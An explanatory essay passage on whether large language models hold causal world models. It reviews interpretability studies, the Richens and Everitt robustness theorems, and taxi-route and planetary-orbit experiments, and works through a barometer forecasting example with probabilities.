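Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, offer a philosophical account of such results. They take understanding to be a grasp of how things are connected, and they distinguish three kinds:

- *Conceptual understanding* connects different appearances of the same thing. Researchers found a direction in the activations of Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures. When they set it to ten times its normal maximum, the model said that it was the bridge.
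- *State-of-the-world understanding* connects things into facts and can keep track of changes. Othello-GPT's representation of the board is the main example.
- *Principled understanding* covers many facts with one rule. A small transformer learned addition with numbers that start again from 0 after 112, much as the hours do on a clock, so that 55 + 71 = 13. It first memorised its training examples and did badly on new ones. After about 10,000 passes through the examples, its accuracy on new sums rose to nearly 100 percent. It had learned to treat numbers as angles and to add them by rotation.

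Beckmann and Queloz argue that large models contain a "motley mix" of such mechanisms, memorised text and crude shortcuts, all working in parallel. Claude 3.5, for instance, adds 36 and 59 by using one mechanism to estimate the size of the sum and others to find its last digits. Beckmann and Queloz also cite an experiment by Merullo and colleagues, who removed the parts of models that matter only for a few particular inputs. The models lost much of their ability to recite texts and answer factual questions from memory, but largely kept their ability to reason logically.

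A worse mechanism can also override a better one. Some models contain a mechanism that handles the logical form of an argument correctly, yet they are less likely to accept a valid argument if its premises are implausible. This could explain why GPT-4o contradicted its own causal diagrams. But a mixture of better and worse mechanisms can explain any pattern of success and failure after the fact. This explanation will be more useful if researchers can predict from a model's activations which mechanism will determine its answer.

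Sceptics reply that combining shortcuts isn't understanding. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell says that models combine heuristics, and François Chollet, who created a well-known test of abstract reasoning, speaks of "program templates". Beckmann and Queloz answer that a template can itself capture a real principle, as in the addition example. They concede that models have more trouble discovering new principles after training.

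Beckmann and Queloz also consider a sceptical argument based on climate models. A climate model may have no variable for jet streams, yet a classifier could find jet streams in its simulated winds, and nobody would say that the model understands them. Perhaps Othello-GPT represents the board only in this sense. Beckmann and Queloz respond that its representation of the board is unusually easy to read, that neighbouring squares have similar representations, and that editing the representation changes the model's moves. In any case, the analogy is a poor argument against causal knowledge, if that means the ability to predict the results of interventions. Scientists use climate models to predict what would happen if atmospheric carbon dioxide doubled, and these predictions don't require the models to understand anything.

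### What about everyday causes?

Little of this evidence concerns everyday causal knowledge in large models. Othello-GPT has 25 million parameters, and the game it models has 64 squares, fixed rules and no hidden information. Beckmann and Queloz compare it to the fruit flies that biologists study. Other researchers have found similar representations of the board in larger and newer language models, but those findings still concern the same simple game.

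Researchers at Anthropic have traced mechanisms in large models (Claude 3.5) for real tasks such as planning a poem and making a medical diagnosis. But a mechanism that links symptoms to a disease could be either causal or associative. Ding and Zhang studied causal questions directly, but the stories they gave the models contained the evidence for the answers. Their results therefore concern how language models handle a causal relation in a text, not whether the language models have a causal model of smoking or the weather. Williams and colleagues list as a research question whether language models represent causal information about real things or only how words are used.

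For the barometer, a convincing result would require researchers to find separate activations for the air pressure, the needle and the storm. Changing the pressure activations should change the model's predictions about both the needle and the storm. If the model has read that someone pushed the needle down, changing the needle activations should not change its prediction about the storm. Neither the Othello work nor Ding and Zhang's experiments included such a test.

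## Why does the answer matter outside the training distribution?

A model that has only associations can answer as well as one with causal knowledge as long as conditions match those that produced the training data. The difference appears *out of distribution*, when those conditions change. The barometer example shows how large this difference can be.

### Two ways to forecast a storm

As before, the pressure is low on 30 percent of days. On those days, the chance of a low needle is 0.95 and the chance of a storm is 0.8. On other days, the chances are 0.05 and 0.1. One forecaster predicts a storm whenever the needle is low. Another measures the air pressure without using the needle and predicts a storm whenever the pressure is low.

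The first forecaster is right if the needle is low and a storm comes, or if the needle is high and no storm comes. The probability of this is

- 0.95 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.77 on low-pressure days, and
- 0.05 × 0.1 + 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.86 on other days.

Forecasts based on the needle are right on 83 percent of all days (0.3 × 0.77 + 0.7 × 0.86 = 0.833), and forecasts based on the pressure are right on 87 percent (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.87).

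Now suppose someone sets every needle by tossing a coin. Storms still come on 31 percent of days, but the needle no longer has anything to do with them, so the first forecaster is right on

0.5 × 0.31 + 0.5 × 0.69 = 0.50 of all days.

That is worse than never predicting a storm, which would be right 69 percent of the time. The second forecaster is still right 87 percent of the time.

The reason is easiest to see if we write the probability of a whole day's events as a product:

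P(pressure, needle, storm) = P(pressure) × P(needle | pressure) × P(storm | pressure).

Each factor describes one mechanism. The coin tosses replace the second factor and leave the other two unchanged. The second forecaster relies only on the third factor. The first forecaster relies on P(storm | needle), which depends on all three, so a change to any of them can make it inaccurate.

Causal mechanisms tend to stay fixed when other parts of a system change, because they usually involve separate physical things. For example, bending a lever inside a barometer does not affect the clouds. But a mechanism can differ between settings. In a drier region, low pressure might bring a storm with probability 0.4 instead of 0.8. The second forecaster would then be right on 75 percent of days, while a forecaster who never predicted a storm would be right on 81 percent. Causal knowledge does not prevent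 this error, but it narrows what needs measuring again to one number, the probability of a storm when pressure is low.

### Must a robust agent have a causal model?

The example shows that causal knowledge can help under changed conditions. Conversely, Richens and Everitt (2024) proved in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that an agent that does well enough under a wide enough range of changes must have learned an approximate causal model.

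Their agent makes one decision and receives a score U. Its *regret* under a shift σ is the difference between the best achievable average score and its own. The shifts are *local interventions*, which change a variable's value without reference to any other variable. For instance, someone might fix the temperature, add 5 degrees to it, or swap "yes" and "no". The shifts also include random mixtures of such changes. Suppose that for every one of them

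(best average score under σ) − (agent's average score under σ) ≤ δ.

Then an observer who knows only how the score is calculated and what the agent would decide under each shift can recover a causal model of everything that affects the score. For each variable V, the recovered probabilities P′ satisfy

|P′(V | causes of V) − P(V | causes of V)| ≤ γ(δ),

where γ(0) = 0 and γ(δ) grows in proportion to δ when δ is small. An agent with no regret therefore yields the exact model. An agent with some regret yields an approximate one, which may leave out weak causal links.

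The proof looks for the points at which the agent changes its mind. Suppose an agent says "storm" or "no storm" without seeing the weather, and scores 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. An observer wants to find out a, the probability of a storm at low pressure. The observer describes this shift to the agent: with probability r, someone prevents any storm, and otherwise someone sets the pressure to low. The probability of a storm is then (1 − r) × a, and the best answer changes from "storm" to "no storm" when this falls below 0.5. If the agent changes its answer at r = 0.375, the observer can calculate that

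a = 0.5 / (1 − 0.375) = 0.8.

The same method, with forced storms and normal pressure, gives the other probability, 0.1. Since the two probabilities differ, pressure affects storms. The observer learned this entirely from the agent's choices, so the agent must have contained the information.

An agent with a regret of up to 0.02 might change its answer at any storm probability from 0.49 to 0.51. The observer's estimate of a would then fall between 0.78 and 0.82. Doubling the permitted regret roughly doubles the possible error.

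### Do the assumptions hold for language models?

The theorem rests on several assumptions, and they don't all suit language models:

- *The decision does not change the things that the score depends on.* This holds for a model that answers exam questions, but not for one that edits files or gives advice that people follow. Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to such cases, because the assumption mainly simplifies the proof.
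- *The best decision depends on conditions.* This is true of most tasks worth studying.
- *The environment is not finely tuned.* In rare cases, a variable can affect what happens without ever changing the average score, and the agent's choices then reveal nothing about it.
- *The agent knows which shift has occurred.* A user often won't mention or even notice the change. But this does not weaken the theorem, because an agent that copes without the information could also cope with it.
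- *The agent has low regret under every local shift and every mixture of them, without further training.* No language model is known to meet this condition, and the drops in accuracy on altered tasks suggest that many do not.

Because of the last condition, the theorem can't show that a particular language model has causal knowledge. It is more useful for showing that a language model without an approximate causal model must do badly under some shift, though it doesn't identify that shift or show that users will ever encounter it. Richens and Everitt expect agents that are robust to fewer shifts to still have some causal knowledge.

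"Learned" also has a weak meaning here, namely that an observer could work out the causal model from the agent's choices. Ned Block's imaginary look-up machine would count as having learned the model if its table had the right entries. The theorem therefore concerns what information a robust agent contains, and leaves open how the agent stores or uses it.

### New goals instead of new conditions

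Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved a related theorem about agents that pursue many goals in an unchanging environment. A goal can have up to n steps, such as fetching a tool, opening a panel and replacing a part. If the agent achieves every such goal at least (1 − δ) times as often as the best possible agent, an observer can work out from its choices how likely each action is to lead to each result. If the true probability is P, the error is at most

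√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For an event with probability 0.5 and an agent with δ = 0.1, the limit is 0.24 for goals of up to 11 steps and 0.07 for goals of up to 101 steps. Longer goals can make up for frequent failure, so an agent with δ = 0.9 and goals of up to 1,001 steps would reveal the probability about as accurately as the first agent does with goals of up to 101 steps.

This proof also relies on choices between two options. Suppose pressing a button opens a door with an unknown probability. The agent can aim for either at most six openings in ten presses or at least seven, and its first move commits it to one goal. A competent agent will choose the more likely goal, so an observer can narrow down the probability by changing the cut-off and seeing which goal the agent chooses. An agent that only has to achieve immediate results need not contain a predictive model.

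The proof assumes that the environment has finitely many states, that the agent sees everything relevant, and that the agent can get from any state to any other. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of their environment or choose partly at random. Random choices make the recovered model less accurate. In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, Richens and colleagues recovered fairly accurate models even though their agents failed completely at some goals.

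A predictive model of this kind contains less causal knowledge than the earlier theorem requires. Suppose the air pressure and the needle always change in the same time step. An agent could predict the result of each of its usual actions without knowing which one moves the other. It would need to know this only if someone interfered with one of them. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new conditions takes strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals. A model's success at many tasks is therefore weaker evidence of causal knowledge than success after the environment has changed.

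### Taxi routes and detours

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, tested how a network that predicts well performs after conditions change. They trained transformers to predict a taxi's next turn in Manhattan from its starting point, destination and previous turns. The training data did not include a map of the 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets.

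One network learned from shortest routes, another from routes that were shortest after random changes to street lengths that imitated traffic, and a third from random wandering. For new trips, 96 to 99 percent of the routes they produced were drivable.

The researchers then replaced some of each network's turns with random legal ones, much as a closed street forces a driver off a planned route. A route to the destination always remained. The table shows how often the networks still produced a valid route:

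| Training routes | No detours | 1% of turns | 10% of turns | 50% of turns | 75% of turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Shortest, with varied traffic | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Random wandering | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |

The first two networks had evidently learned which turns usually follow one another on efficient routes, and this knowledge was of little use once they left those routes. But Vafa and colleagues also criticized the third network, because the map they drew from its routes included streets that ran in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. MIT's *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn’t have a coherent understanding* (2024) reported that the model gave near-perfect directions without an accurate internal map.

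Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, looked inside these networks and reached a different conclusion about the third, finding that it had a map and used it. They could read the taxi's current intersection from the network's activations with at least 90 percent accuracy for 99.6 percent of intersections. They also edited the activations to "move" the taxi to another intersection next to its destination. For 94 percent of the intersections they tested, the network then usually chose the correct turn from the new position.

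The model made errors because its internal record of the taxi's position was sometimes wrong. It stores thousands of intersections in overlapping patterns of activation, so if the signal for the current intersection is weak, the signal for another can replace it. This tended to happen when the taxi had made at least 60 moves and was still at least 20 moves from its destination. Such situations made up 0.1 percent of the training data but 5.4 percent of one of the tests. When the researchers strengthened the signal for the correct position, the share of routes without an impossible turn rose from 91.5 to 97.3 percent.

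The two networks trained on shortest routes did have poor maps. The same method could reliably read only 13 and 17 percent of intersections from their activations. A network may therefore fail on detours because it lacks a map or because it uses a good map unreliably, and its routes alone do not show which. The difference matters for repair because strengthening a position signal can help only a network that already represents its position.

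### Orbits without gravity

A network can also make excellent predictions from quantities that have little to do with the cause. In the 17th century, Johannes Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses, which made accurate predictions possible. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force that depends on the masses m₁ and m₂ of the two bodies and the distance r between them:

F ∝ m₁m₂ / r².

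Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted the planets' next positions almost perfectly. They then trained it further on examples of the force on each planet and searched for a formula that matched its answers for new cases. In five samples of solar systems, they found five different formulas, all wrong. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. The same search found Newton's law every time for a simple program that received the true positions, velocities and masses.

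Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it had a separate rule of thumb for each task. They also gave OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro a planet's positions at 450 times and the size of the force at ten of those times, then asked for the missing forces. Most answers were poor. But the prompt did not identify the values as forces, so the test shows little about whether these models can apply Newton's law when told it is relevant.

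In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced part of the original network's failure to its input. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and treated each interval as a separate symbol, so the network had to learn which positions were close together. Liu and colleagues used ordinary numbers instead and added noise during training to keep small errors from growing.

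What the new networks learned depended on how many past positions they could use. With 100 positions, a linear probe could read the shape of the orbit's ellipse from the activations almost perfectly (R² of 0.998, where 1 is perfect), but the force less well (about 0.9). With two positions, the probe could read the force almost perfectly (0.999), but the ellipse less well. The network with 100 positions made better predictions, because fitting an ellipse to many points is less sensitive to noise. Training for accuracy alone would therefore favour Kepler's method of fitting an ellipse over Newton's method of calculating the force.

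Liu and colleagues speculate that the force-based network would cope better with situations unlike its training data, though they did not test this. If an asteroid hit a planet and changed its speed, a network that uses two positions would need only two from after the collision, while one that uses 100 would at first fit a single ellipse to parts of two orbits. But even the force-based network could not have learned what a heavier sun would do, because the sun's mass was the same throughout its training data.

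### Can a model's internal variables warn of errors?

If mechanisms matter under changed conditions, checking whether a network's usual mechanism is still working should help predict its mistakes. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tested this on Llama 3 8B, an open model from 2024, in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*.

In one of their five tasks, the model must say whether an item's price lies between two limits. Earlier work had found activations that carry intermediate results for this task, such as whether the price is above the lower limit. The researchers copied these activations from a new question into questions the model had already answered correctly, then checked whether the answers changed as they should if the copied result was right. This is the same kind of swap as in an interchange intervention, but it is used to judge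 a single answer.

The usual alternative is a confidence score, based on the probability the model assigns to its own answer. To compare the methods, the researchers changed details that shouldn't affect the answers, such as the currency sign or the language. The table below shows how often each method ranks a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. For confidence, it gives the best of the four versions they tried.

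| Task and change | Model's accuracy | Confidence | Internal variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price limits, new currency format | 96% → 91% | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Who received the object, new language | 98% → 83% | 0.77 | 1.00 |
| Recalling facts, new worked examples | 90% → 78% | 0.74 | 0.93 |
| Multiple-choice exam, added distraction | 65% → 55% | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| Following an instruction, greater length | 97% → 96% | 0.93 | 0.86 |

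Checking the internal variables worked best under 8 of the 10 changes and improved the average score by 13.84 percent over earlier methods. It had little or no advantage under the original conditions. Huang and colleagues found less benefit on the exam, probably because its questions cover many subjects and researchers know little about how the model answers them.

The "causal" variables in this study are causes of the network's answers. They need not represent causes in the world, and most of the tasks weren't about causes. A network could base all its storm forecasts on an internal variable that represents the barometer needle's reading. If someone randomised the needles, the network would keep using that variable and its forecasts would become unreliable. This method wouldn't detect this, because it only detects when a network stops using its usual mechanism.

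### Is causal knowledge always needed?

A defender of associative learning can reply that with enough variety in the training data, few cases are really new. The taxi results support this. A taxi that wanders at random takes many inefficient routes, so the network trained on random routes had data on the places a detour leads to. That network also had more data, but quantity is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the network trained with varied traffic had 31 million routes and still failed.

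However, the network trained on random wandering was also the only one of the three with a good map. Variety seems to have helped it partly by making the true structure worth learning. This is consistent with Richens and Everitt's theorem that an agent can't do well under many different conditions without an approximate causal model. Relying on variety alone also becomes impractical as systems grow. A system with 20 mechanisms that can each take two forms has over a million combinations, but a learner that represents the mechanisms separately has to learn only 40 forms.

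Causal knowledge can also fail if it concerns the wrong variables. Suppose the forecaster who relies on air pressure moves to a mountain top, where the pressure is always below the valley's normal level. The forecaster will predict a storm every day and will be right only 31 percent of the time if storms are as common there as in the valley. The forecaster was right that pressure affects storms, but the relevant variable is the pressure relative to the normal level at that height.

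Vafa and colleagues found a related problem in networks trained on Othello. When they fine-tuned a network to predict the state of the board, it often predicted a board with the wrong discs but the right legal moves. A representation that groups boards by their legal moves is enough for choosing a legal move, but not for working out who is winning.

Finally, many changes leave useful associations intact. If the barometer moves to a stormier region where the pressure is low on 60 percent of days, forecasts from the needle are right 81 percent of the time, down from 83, and forecasts from the pressure are right 84 percent of the time, down from 87. Using causal knowledge to forecast from the pressure instead of the needle would therefore gain little there. An association may weaken only when a change affects one of the links that produce it, and identifying those changes requires at least some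 causal knowledge.

### Which uses depend on it most?

The difference matters much more when people use a model to act in new settings than when it summarises a report or answers a common health question, where the relevant conditions rarely change. Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have received a treatment that cures some diseases and has side effects. Symptoms that indicated one disease on the old ward may now indicate another, or be caused by the treatment. The doctor can't experiment on patients to relearn these associations, and neither could a medical AI system.

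The effects of new treatments and policies are even harder to predict, because no records of them exist. A policy can also destroy the association it relies on. Suppose an insurer notices that low barometer readings go with storm damage and starts paying farmers whenever their barometers drop. The farmers now have a reason to push the needles down. A model that had learned only the association would have recommended this policy, because the association held strongly in past data.

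Diagnosing a failure also depends on causal knowledge, because part of the system no longer works as usual. If storms keep arriving while the needle stays high, someone who knows the mechanism can suspect a leak in the barometer's capsule and test for it. A model that has learned only from working barometers has seen no comparable cases.

Average benchmark scores are a poor guide to how a model will do in these situations, because most test questions resemble the training data. If the needle were randomised on 1 percent of the days in a weather test, a forecaster who relied on it would still score 83.0 percent, down from 83.3. The two taxi networks whose performance collapsed after a few detours had chosen a legal next turn nearly 100 percent of the time.

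Even a program with no knowledge can get a high score on a test. Vafa and colleagues describe a game in which two players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000. A program that ignores the board and picks a column at random would make a legal move in more than 99 percent of positions. It could make an illegal move only in the rare positions where a column is full.
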